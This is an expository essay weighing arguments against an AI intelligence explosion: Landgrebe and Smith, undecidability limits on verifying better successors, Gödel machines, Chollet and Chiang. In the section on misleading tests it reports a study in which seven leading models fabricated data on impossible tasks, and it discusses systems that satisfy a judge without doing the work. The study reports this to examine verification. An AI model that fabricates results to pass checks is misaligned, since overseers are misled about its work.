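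Fjelland nevertheless recommends changing the book's title and removing its subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, because machines could come to rule the world in a looser sense without general intelligence. People who rely on technology lose skills they no longer practise. In 1995 the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system whose antenna had failed, and sailed off course for more than a day until they ran aground.

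### Crows, conversation and paid work

By Smith's account, he and Landgrebe published the first edition of their book in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. Smith writes in *LLMs and practical knowledge* that nothing in their arguments has changed since. The second edition applies those arguments to large language models and adds a chapter on the limits of physics. It also discusses practical intelligence, which is knowing how to do something as distinct from knowing facts about it. For example, someone who has read a lot about bicycles may still be unable to ride one.

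Conversation is a direct test of their view, since the book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They expected conversation programs to miss puns, for example, or to answer a cry for help with a routine question. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When the program was the language model GPT-4.5, told to act as a particular kind of character, participants chose it 73% of the time.

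Five minutes of typing does not test pauses, tone of voice or a friendship that lasts for years, so the result does not show mastery of conversation. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that no program can implement a model of how people behave in dialogue, unless that claim covers only complete models. If it does, the result suggests that an incomplete model can be very good.

Paid work is a broader test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

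Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on most projects, and the index includes only work that people can deliver by computer. It does not test whether a robot could find food, avoid cats and make tools out of twigs, as a crow does. The prediction about crows therefore remains open for abilities that require a body, but it now looks badly wrong for work at a computer. The score also rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, which would be hard to explain if present methods were close to a fixed mathematical limit well below human ability.

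### Whether success at tasks is intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith's best defence is that such results do not measure intelligence. They adopt the philosopher Max Scheler's definition, under which an animal or person behaves intelligently by responding suitably to a new kind of situation, suddenly and without trial and error. By this definition, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated leading human players at Go, was better at the game than people but not more intelligent. On their view, a language model computes likely sequences of symbols from patterns in its training text, and understands neither the question nor its own answer.

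This definition usefully separates the ability to handle new problems from a large stock of memorized answers. Many freelance projects resemble earlier ones, so a high score on the index might partly reflect familiarity. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for the argument's proponents, because no training text contained it. They could reply that the proof was not Claude's work alone.

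They also credit a machine's designers with what it produces, just as the credit for Cologne Cathedral goes to the people who built it. But if designers always get the credit, no achievement by a machine could count as evidence that it is intelligent. People don't credit a mathematician's teachers with proving her theorems. Scheler's ban on trial and error is also a problem, because it would rule out as unintelligent a mathematician who tried a dozen approaches before one worked.

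Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machines will never have consciousness or a will. The wider disagreement is about *functionalism*, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does, not what it is made of. A commentary in *Nature* declared that AGI had already arrived. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces that claim to functionalism. Someone who rejects functionalism can accept all of a machine's test results and still deny that it thinks.

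A singularity does not depend on whether functionalism is true. I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it can do, and a machine could design a better chip without being conscious. Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI also includes a machine that merely copes with problems as well as people do. Premise A1 requires human-like intelligence, so it excludes such a machine unless coping counts as intelligence.

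The defence therefore weakens their case against the singularity. If "AGI" means a machine with intelligence in Scheler's sense, they need a further argument for premise D3, because a machine without such intelligence might still do the engineering that a singularity requires. If it means a machine that can do the work, D3 is more plausible, but the rising scores on the Remote Labor Index are evidence against their conclusion that AGI is impossible.

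## Whether a machine can design and verify a better machine

Before an intelligence explosion could begin, a machine that could do all of an engineer's work would still have to design something better than itself. Many people feel that nothing can do that. A related doubt, which mathematicians can state more exactly, is that a machine might design a better successor but have no reliable way to tell that it was better.

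### Whether anything can make something smarter than itself

The premise that nothing can make something smarter than itself sounds like the rule that no machine can put out more energy than it takes in. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, makes this comparison in a survey of possible obstacles, though he leaves open whether such software is possible. If intelligence is a resource, he suggests, producing more of it would be like perpetual motion. He also attempts a proof by contradiction. Slightly simplified, it runs:

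1. Suppose that a program cannot solve a certain problem.
2. Suppose that it rewrites itself, and that the new version solves the problem.
3. The rewriting was then part of the original program's way of solving the problem.
4. So the original program could solve the problem after all, which contradicts line 1.

Line 4 uses "could" more loosely than line 1 uses "cannot". Someone who could learn to read French by next year still cannot read it today. In the loose sense, a machine that will eventually build a superintelligence can already do whatever the superintelligence will do. This does not rule out an intelligence explosion, which only requires later machines to do things that earlier ones could not.

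Yampolskiy also reports a more exact result by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. Suppose one program writes a second, the second writes a third, and so on, with no outside input. Anyone who has the first program can reproduce the millionth by running the series and stopping at number 1,000,000, which takes only 20 bits to write down. If the information in a program is the length of the shortest program that prints it, the millionth contains at most about 20 bits more than the first. The bound is correct, but the programs' ability can still grow enormously, just as the thief who tried every number could open the safe without gaining any information in this sense.

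One counterexample is enough to refute the premise. Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced people. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that a program could learn to play draughts better than the person who wrote it. Many great mathematicians surpassed all their teachers.

None of these examples is quite the case Good described. Natural selection does not design on purpose, teachers do not build their pupils' brains, and Samuel's program was better only at draughts. The AI researcher François Chollet treats the lack of a full precedent as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But the examples show that a maker can produce an ability it does not already have. Samuel needed only a program that could adjust its play and a way to tell which adjustments helped.

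Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, warns against concluding too much from past failures. If living cells did not reproduce, people might have thought self-reproduction impossible because no factory could copy itself. Hall also considers opposing evidence, such as the fact that chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. The example of science persuades him most. Each scientist forgets, ages and dies, but the scientific community keeps learning, with no obvious upper limit. He argues that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that does the work of the whole community. Such a machine might design a successor that no single scientist could.

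### What no program can decide

The more serious doubt is about verification, and it starts from the halting problem. Suppose there is a predictor, a program that correctly determines whether any given program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the predictor on its own code. This program runs forever if the predictor outputs "it stops", and stops if the predictor outputs "it runs forever". The predictor is wrong either way, so no such predictor can exist. Alan Turing published a proof along these lines in 1936.

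Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. Playing chess well is an example. Any program can be joined to a good chess program so that the chess begins only after the first program stops. The combination plays good chess if the first program stops, and never makes a move if it does not. A program that could always determine whether another program plays chess well could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than a thousand lines, which a computer can answer by counting.

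Whether a rewritten program is better than the original usually depends on how it behaves. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an automatic judge that compares an AI with a proposed new version and always reaches a verdict. They prove that no such judge can accept every real improvement and reject everything else for all possible programs. Their counterexample is another contrarian program, which runs the judge on itself, then performs badly if the judge accepts it and well if the judge rejects it.

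Moser and colleagues describe the mathematics as classical and close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They also rule out several ways around the result. A judge that uses randomness cannot keep its chance of error to a third or less in every case. Hiding the judge's code makes the contrarian program harder to write, but such a program still exists. A judge also cannot always pick out an improvement from a list of proposals that contains one.

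Either guarantee is easy to provide alone, since a judge can reject every update to avoid accepting a bad one, or accept every update to avoid missing a good one. The theorem does not cover a judge that consults a person, but this is not evidence that people can do better, since nobody has a method that settles every halting question either.

### A machine that waits for proof

The best-known design for a machine that accepts only real improvements comes from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a mathematical statement can refer to itself. It works as follows:

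1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and what it knows about its surroundings.
2. A proof searcher, which is also part of its code, works through possible rewrites and possible proofs about them.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would serve the goal better than continuing to search.
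4. When it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may replace any of its code, including the proof searcher.

If the axioms are true, every change the machine makes is an improvement by the standard of its goal. But Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some truths unprovable. Moser and colleagues show that a machine that relies on proofs to judge changes therefore misses infinitely many real improvements. For example, to prove that a new version is better, the machine may have to prove that the old version would run forever without giving an answer, and no such set of axioms can prove every truth of that kind.

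Self-reference causes a second problem when the successor will also change itself only after finding a proof. One way for the machine to approve such a successor would be to show that everything the successor proves is true, so all its later changes will be good. But a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The machine could prove this about a successor that used weaker axioms, but then each generation would need weaker axioms than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this obstacle in 2013. The obstacle does not affect changes that the machine can justify directly, such as replacing a sorting routine with a faster one that gives the same results.

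Yampolskiy also mentions the "procrastination paradox". If making a change tomorrow is as good as making it today, a machine may put it off every day and never make it. A goal that values earlier results more highly removes this problem.

In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber answers those who might find his Gödel machine too restrictive. If no rewrite is provably useful, he writes, "then humans will not find one either". He is right if he means that people will not find a proof where none exists. But engineers often adopt changes that they cannot prove useful, and many of those changes work. Recent systems that borrow the machine's name mostly do without proof. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own code and keeps changes based on benchmark results.

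### Recent theorems and their assumptions

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AGI. It defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time and computing. The argument assumes that some AI systems meet the definition and others do not, and that this depends only on their behaviour. Majumdar concludes that no program, including one that a system runs on itself, can correctly certify for every system whether it is an AGI. Majumdar therefore calls any plan for recursive self-improvement that relies on such certification "ill-posed", but says that this is not an argument against progress in AI.

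The proof's weak point is that it applies Rice's theorem, which is about programs that may run forever, to Majumdar's systems, which must all keep to a budget. If the budget stops every run and the list of tasks is finite, a judge can settle the question by running the system on every task. When there are too many tasks for that, a random sample gives a good estimate. If a system passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tasks, the judge can be 95% confident that it fails no more than about one task in a thousand.

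Majumdar also shows that a small change in the mix of tasks can make a system that met the definition fail it. This result is more troublesome for self-improvement because a more capable successor would probably take on new kinds of work, and tests on the old tasks might be a poor guide to how well it would do.

Limited self-knowledge may also prevent a machine from improving itself. Von Neumann proposed a critical size for machines that build machines, and he also held that a machine needs a description of itself to reproduce. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar threshold for AI. It hypothesizes that a system can keep improving itself without help only if it can obtain a sufficiently complete description of the part it is improving, simulate that part and change it.

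A machine can hold a complete description of itself. Yampolskiy raises a version of the objection that this is impossible because the description would have to contain a description of the description, and so on. But programmers have long written programs that print their own full text, and the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own code and work with it. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct an introspective program on paper.

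They find no evidence that current language models have this complete access to themselves. They add that this is a judgement about how the models are built and does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. A model could get much of the description by reading its own code from a file, if its developers allowed it. In any case, the proposed condition is for a system that changes itself, whereas Good's machine only has to design another one, just as engineers design language models without a complete description of their own brains.

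Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improving systems describes a "separation result" that seems to go further. They summarize it as showing that no amount of internal revision can produce the jump in capability that accounts of recursive self-improvement often assume. The paper they cite has since changed its title and much of its content. In the current version, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) argues that when a program rewrites itself, including the part that does the rewriting, the whole process is still a computation that one fixed program can carry out. No fixed program solves the halting problem, so no self-revising program can either. Even if the program can consult an outside source of answers, it cannot solve the halting problem for programs that consult the same source.

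The theorem assumes that a program must be right in every case and may use unlimited time and memory. By that standard, a crude chess program that searches every line of play is as good as the best one, because it would eventually find the best move. A superintelligence could likewise differ from a human engineer only in speed and efficiency, which the theorem does not take into account. Lu writes that the result does not limit practical improvement, so Chen and colleagues overstate it. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) combines Lu's theorem with limits on verification and on information in closed loops, but distinguishes the combined limit from the claim that "capability cannot grow".

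### Testing one change at a time

Undecidability theorems rule out a method that works in every case, but engineers do not need one. No program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop, yet anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" will stop. A self-improving machine could likewise consider only the changes it can test and keep those that work.

The tests need not be very accurate. Suppose one proposed change in a hundred is a real improvement, and a test passes 80% of the improvements and 5% of the other changes. Only 14% of the changes that pass will be improvements. If the machine keeps only changes that pass three such tests, and the tests make independent errors, the figure rises to 98%. The machine will also reject about half of the real improvements, which slows progress but does not stop it.

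Moser and colleagues prove that a time limit restores a version of the guarantee. The judge considers a fixed number of proposed versions and runs each for a fixed number of steps. If any proposed version has a better timed score than the current one, the judge will find one that does. The contrarian program no longer works because it would have to run the judge inside itself, which would take longer than the time limit.

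The theorems therefore support the claim that no machine can have a general method that certifies every better successor and no others. As Moser and colleagues say, this does not imply that a machine cannot produce better successors. Human engineers have no such general method either, yet AI companies have produced a long series of improved models.

### When tests mislead

Critics can reply that a high test score is not the same as real ability, and that the difference could grow as a machine keeps improving itself. Moser and colleagues give an example that involves no cheating. A program can do ten tasks, but too slowly to score any points on a timed test. An update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. Its timed score rises from 0 to 1, so the judge accepts the update, although the program can now do only nine tasks. After five such updates, its timed score is 5 and it can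 do only five tasks. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

AI systems can also learn to satisfy a judge without doing the work. Chen and colleagues cite a study of seven leading models that included scientific tasks with missing data. All seven made up data instead of reporting that the task was impossible, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. A judge that saw only the finished results might have accepted them. Requiring a change to pass several tests does not help if the same trick works on all of them, because the tests' errors are not independent.

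Yampolskiy worries that errors could build up over generations, as mutations do. A flaw that does no harm at first is hard to detect, and later versions may depend on the code that contains it. If each generation had a 1% chance of gaining a serious hidden flaw, and nobody repaired any, the chance of having none after 100 generations would be 37%. Later tests may find old flaws, however, so the outcome depends on whether the system repairs them faster than it adds new ones.

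Some systems can already detect that a test has become misleading. Chen and colleagues describe one, A-Evolve-Training, that spent several weeks improving a language model with no person involved. Partway through, new versions set record scores on its internal test but did no better on an outside one. The system detected this and began to treat high internal scores as evidence against a new version. It could correct itself because it had the outside results to compare against.

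A machine may also have to judge a successor more intelligent than itself, and Yampolskiy notes that nobody knows how to test general intelligence above the tester's own level. For many specific tasks, though, the judge can be much less capable than what it judges. A beginner can tell who won a chess game, and a proof checker can verify a proof it could never have produced.

An intelligence explosion requires machines that are better at improving machines, and a test of ability may still leave out that skill. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can keep producing AI agents that are better at their tasks without becoming any better at producing improvements. The direct test is to have each candidate design a successor and then compare the successors, which adds another round of development for every candidate.

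## The argument that intelligence depends on its surroundings

A machine that could design and test a better successor would still need computers to run it on, experiments to learn from and problems to work on. François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, argues in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that such surroundings limit intelligence more than the brain or program does.

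### Chollet's argument

In outline, the essay runs:

1. Intelligence is always specialized. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human at being human.
2. A brain achieves little without a body, a culture and tools.
3. People with exceptionally high IQs rarely have an exceptional impact, so something other than brainpower must be holding them back.
4. No person has designed an intelligence greater than their own. Only civilization as a whole could do it, with the work of countless people over a long time.
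5. Civilization already improves itself, and science advances at a steady pace even though the resources spent on it grow exponentially.
6. Better AI will join this process as earlier tools did, without making it explode.

Chollet accepts that civilization may eventually produce AI more intelligent than any person, but he denies that this would lead to runaway acceleration in progress.

The best part of the argument is about bottlenecks and does not depend on a theorem. Chollet compares a brain to the conveyor belt in a factory. Speeding up the belt does not raise output if the rest of the line cannot keep up. If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments to finish, infinitely fast thinking would only double the speed of their research. To go faster still, they would have to shorten the experiments, and then something else might hold them up.

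### The No Free Lunch theorem

For step 1, Chollet relies on a theorem that David Wolpert, one of the physicists Open Philanthropy consulted about the brain, published with William Macready in 1997. It concerns searches, such as looking for the highest point in a landscape. A problem *f* assigns one of a finite number of values to each of a finite number of places. Take any two search methods, *a* and *b*, that never look in the same place twice. For any number of looks *m* and any sequence of values *y*:

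Σ P(y | f, m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, b)

*P* is the probability that the first *m* points a method checks have exactly the values *y*, in that order. Each sum runs over every possible *f*. If all problems are equally likely, the two methods have the same chance of any given run of results. One of the two can be random search, so no method beats random search on average. Chollet concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem.

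A small example shows how much depends on the assumption that all problems are equally likely. Three boxes, A, B and C, stand in a row. Each either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Two searchers each open A and then one more box. The first expects coins to lie together, so she opens B if A held a coin and C if it did not. The second does the opposite. Now suppose coins do lie together, so that B never differs from both A and C. This rules out only two arrangements: a coin in B alone, and coins in A and C only.

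| Arrangements that can occur | First searcher's second box holds a coin | Second searcher's second box holds a coin |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| The six in which coins lie together | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The two searchers do equally well over all eight arrangements, as the theorem requires. In the more orderly world, the first is twice as successful, because the arrangements that would let the second catch up never occur there.

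The real world is orderly too, and an intelligence explosion would require machines to outdo people only in this world. In *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the theorem trivial and writes that using it to draw useful conclusions about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". Häggström objected similarly to Dembski, whose averages also gave every pattern equal weight.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay step by step in December 2017, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the organization he co-founded.) He uses coin tosses to show that one method can be more general than another even if none works everywhere. Someone who considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely must still give even odds after a thousand heads in a row. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance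 is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession does well with any biased coin, because it estimates the chance of heads from the tosses so far:

chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 151/227, or about two thirds, that the next toss will be heads. But the rule cannot detect when heads and tails strictly alternate, whereas a person soon would. People can therefore learn more kinds of pattern than the rule can, and a machine might learn more kinds than people.

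The theorem also applies to humans and octopuses. Averaged over all possible problems, neither does better than chance, yet humans can solve problems that octopuses can't, such as how to reach the Moon. If the theorem allows that difference in ability, it also allows a similar one between machines and people.

### Brains and their surroundings

Chollet's second step has more supporting evidence. Children who grow up without human contact fail to learn language and may never catch up. Chollet doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because human brains are innately prepared to use hands, a mouth and a moving head. He infers that intelligence can grow only if mind, senses and surroundings develop together.

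Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience, but points out that this does not show how much it needs or how long it takes to get it. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, took three days to surpass what people had learned about the game over centuries. Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can simulate the whole environment, which it cannot do for a drug trial.

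Unlike a child raised in the wild, a language model receives much of human culture before anyone gives it a task, because developers train it on a large part of what people have written. In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter mocks the idea that the mind cannot improve without the body. By that logic, he writes, a faster processor could not speed up a computer unless its owner also bought a better keyboard.

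Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, partly agrees with Chollet about exceptional people. He accepts that some individuals have changed history, but thinks intelligence alone seldom explains their influence. He cites William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and later worked in minor clerical jobs. Aaronson answers by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein.

Neither list of people tests what a much better brain could do. Yudkowsky observes that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. Human brains all have nearly the same design, partly because sexual reproduction shuffles genes. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population had each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to build on. Comparing people to find the possible range of intelligence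 is like comparing bicycles to find the possible range of vehicle speeds. Yudkowsky suggests that the same reasoning would let someone who saw that no chimpanzee builds rockets conclude that humans could not build them either.

Chollet's supporters have a good answer to the question about chimpanzees, which is that people had modern brains for perhaps 200,000 years before any of them built a rocket, so the brain alone was not enough. But culture alone is not enough either. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son, and she never learned to speak.

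Both facts fit two accounts of how brains and surroundings combine. On one account, the weaker of the two sets the limit. If surroundings are now the weaker, as Chollet believes, better brains will change nothing. On the other account, the two multiply, so doubling either one doubles the result. Intelligence depends on its surroundings on both accounts, so this dependence cannot show that better minds would make no difference.

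Yudkowsky tests Chollet's account by imagining AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have computers to work with, but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI might progress 50 times as fast. For a fixed programme of work, this would mean that only about 2% of the time now goes on things that faster thinking cannot shorten. If the share is 20%, the gain cannot exceed fivefold. Yudkowsky expects the researchers to reduce that share by choosing smaller and quicker experiments. This is plausible up to a point, but some questions about large models require training a large model. Even a fivefold gain would contradict the claim that brains are not a bottleneck at all.

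### Whether self-improving systems advance in a straight line

Step 4 is that no one has yet designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet writes that if one person could do this in a lifetime, one of the billions of people who have lived would already have done it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replies that this reasoning would rule out solving any unsolved problem. For example, billions of people had also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026.

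Chollet also argues that if it takes a whole civilization to build a superhuman AI, one such AI will not be able to build a better one alone. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes no single agent can go much further where civilization has already made a great effort. He cites AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, along with a chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum, led by four chess masters. Evidently a thousand brains are not a thousand times as good as one. But a single chess game is hard to divide among many people, whereas AI researchers can run many experiments at once. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players.

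The fifth step is the most important because it concerns speed. In *François Chollet*, an AI Podcast clip from an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Chollet cites work in which Michael Nielsen asked experts to rate the significance of past discoveries. The ratings showed no upward trend, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. Chollet attributes this to "exponential friction", meaning that the easy discoveries come first, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and larger groups spend more time communicating. Ten researchers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while a thousand form 499,500.

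He compares science to a device whose engine pushes harder the more it accelerates. Air friction would limit the device to some top speed. If the air were removed, another limit, such as the speed of light, would apply.

Chollet's critics disagree with him about the history of scientific progress. Barak thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make better tools. For example, quantum physics helped engineers build computers that now help physicists. Yudkowsky largely accepts Chollet's description of recent decades but attributes it to bureaucracy, and says progress over the past 10,000 years was plainly not linear. Chollet also writes that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor. Yudkowsky cites the world economy as a counterexample, since it has grown roughly exponentially for long periods.

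Some of this disagreement is about how to measure progress. In the essay, Chollet says that computers have become only incrementally more useful since 1992, though the number of transistors in them has grown enormously. Progress over that period is exponential if measured in transistors, but roughly linear if measured by what Chollet counts as usefulness. There is no agreed measure of scientific progress that could settle which to use.

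Even if science has advanced linearly, AI research may not. Suppose each discovery takes twice as much work as the one before. If the number of researchers doubles every ten years, they will make about one discovery a decade, so exponentially growing effort produces linear progress. Now suppose the researchers are AI programs, and each discovery increases how much research they can do in a year. If their output quadruples each time, each discovery takes half as long as the last and progress accelerates, but if it grows by only half, each takes a third longer and progress slows. Past scientific progress depended on how fast people could train and pay scientists, so we can't use it to tell which of these will happen.

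Even if progress has a top speed, that speed could be high. Yudkowsky points out that a supernova is not infinitely hot, but nobody could survive one in a fireproof suit. Linear progress can also be fast. A more recent essay, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, shares Chollet's view that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, but still expects AI to bring momentous and destabilizing changes within a few years.

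Chollet told Fridman that his argument is "not like a mathematical proof of anything" and that he wanted to question a popular narrative. This is a much weaker claim than the one in his essay's title. Aaronson found some valuable criticisms in the essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility, and he thought Chollet's certainty was as unjustified as Kurzweil's certainty in the opposite view.

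### Chiang and the self-improving civilization

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, published in *The New Yorker* in 2021. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang says an intelligence explosion looks "less plausible" the more closely one examines its assumptions. Chiang does not claim to have proved it impossible.

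Believers in a singularity imagine that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone's IQ from 300 to 350, and so on upwards. Chiang sees no reason to think that intelligence works this way. In *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, the pseudonymous blogger cowtrix replies that going from 300 to 301 sounds easier, and that fifty such steps would reach 350. But fifty steps would reach 350 only if the steps did not shrink, which neither this reply nor Good's argument establishes.

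Chiang's example from programming shows how self-improvement can stop after one round. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run, and an optimizing compiler produces instructions that run faster. If programmers translate an optimizing compiler with a crude one, the optimizing compiler works correctly but slowly. They can then use it to translate its own code, which gives a faster version of the same compiler. Repeating this step brings no further gain, because the faster version uses the same methods.

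Further improvement requires inventing a new method. For compilers, people used to do this, but programs can now search for methods too. In 2023 DeepMind's AlphaDev found shorter sequences of instructions for sorting small lists, and programmers added them to a widely used software library. The compiler example shows why repetition is not enough, but it does not rule out a program that looks for new ideas and tests them.

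Chiang also considers an AI that is as capable as an average programmer but runs a hundred times as fast. He compares a year of its work to locking someone in a room for a century with one programming task, and doubts much would come of it because inventors build on one another's work. He thinks recursive self-improvement does happen, but "at the level of human civilization as a whole" (quoted by de Vries in *Until Its Time Comes*). No lone genius could have built the atomic bomb, and Chiang suggests that the Manhattan Project needed the combined populations of the United States and Europe behind it.

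Jetse de Vries, another science-fiction writer, agrees with most of this but objects that AI researchers do not lock their programs in a room. He suggests that the attempt to build AGI may be today's Manhattan Project.

### A population of AI researchers

Chollet and Chiang both say that self-improvement happens among many minds that share tools, keep records and build on one another's work. A large population of AIs doing research could fit much of that description. They would start with humanity's written culture, and any of them could save a result where all the others could read it. Barak agrees with Chollet about individuals but accepts that simulating merely average humans, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate scientific discovery.

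The argument for an intelligence explosion does not require a single mind. Yudkowsky replies to Chollet that it makes little difference whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred if it acts coherently, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he uses "agency" to include well-coordinated groups. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to, which at an AI company today is the staff and the models together.

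A million copies of one model may still all overlook the same idea, because they lack the varied educations and hunches of a population of human scientists. Zenil's finding that models from the same family tend to err in similar ways is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Developers could train the copies differently, but they would have to do so deliberately and check that it worked.

The programs would also still need people to supply power and chips, the part of Chiang's condition that a data centre cannot meet by itself. This dependence would not necessarily prevent acceleration. The physicists of the Manhattan Project depended on farmers for food, but they could make rapid progress without the farmers understanding nuclear physics.

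A critic can add that researchers in a data centre would run short of worthwhile problems. People learn what is wrong with a medicine or a factory robot by using it, which takes time. This is a serious problem for a machine that is supposed to surpass people at everything, but a smaller one for AI research, where many of the questions are about software. An intelligence explosion might therefore begin in AI research and spread to other fields only as fast as the machines could gain experience in them.

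If a population of AIs doing research counts as part of civilization, an intelligence explosion could happen even if Chollet and Chiang are right that only civilization improves itself. Their case would then depend on how severe the bottlenecks are, which researchers have to measure.

### What Chollet has said since

Chollet now works on the kind of system he doubted in his essay. His laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build AI that writes short programs to explain what it observes. The Decoder describes the goal as an AI that improves itself through experience and speeds up science. Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of an interview from March 2026, reports that he expected AGI by about 2030 and wanted to remove people from the cycle of improvement, but gave his approach a 10–15% chance of success.

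He has since brought that forecast forward because of results on a test he helped to create. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into small video games whose rules and aim it must discover by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that model in September 2026. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) gives a score of 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and quotes Chollet as saying that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted.

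In 2017 Chollet described AI at the time as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks". A model that can work out the rules of unfamiliar games is much less specialized, although games on a screen are still only a small part of the world.

The essay already allowed that civilization would produce superhuman AI, so an earlier date for AGI is not a retraction. Ndea's aim is harder to reconcile with the essay. Chollet asked in 2017 whether superhuman AIs could develop AI greater than themselves, and answered, "No, no more than any of us can." A system that kept improving without people would prove that answer wrong, though friction might still keep its progress linear.

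## Whether each improvement is harder than the last

Chollet's "exponential friction" belongs to a wider argument that progress in AI will slow itself down. Machines might keep designing better successors, but if each improvement takes more work than the last, the gains could be too small or too slow to amount to an explosion. People who argue this usually accept that machines may surpass human ability, and deny only that progress will accelerate.

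### Gains that shrink

Walsh considers an AI in which each generation improves by half as much as the one before. He writes that such a system would never more than double its intelligence, even if it improved itself infinitely many times. If its ability starts at 1 and the first gain is ½, it rises to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and so on towards 2.

The limit of 2 depends on the size of the first gain, because gains that halve each time add up to twice the first one. If ability started at 1 and the first gain were 50, ability would approach 101. Halving gains therefore rule out unlimited growth but not a very large increase.

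Gains can also keep shrinking while their total grows without limit. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, gives the example of the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which eventually passes every number. But the sum grows extremely slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. If each term is the gain from one generation, and a generation takes a month, the total would take more than a thousand years to pass 10. Yampolskiy also suggests that a better system might make more important discoveries, in which case the gains might not shrink at all.

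In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves gave one reason to expect shrinking gains, which they called the "complexity brake". In a passage that Walsh quotes, they argue that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves expected this to slow progress towards understanding the mind.

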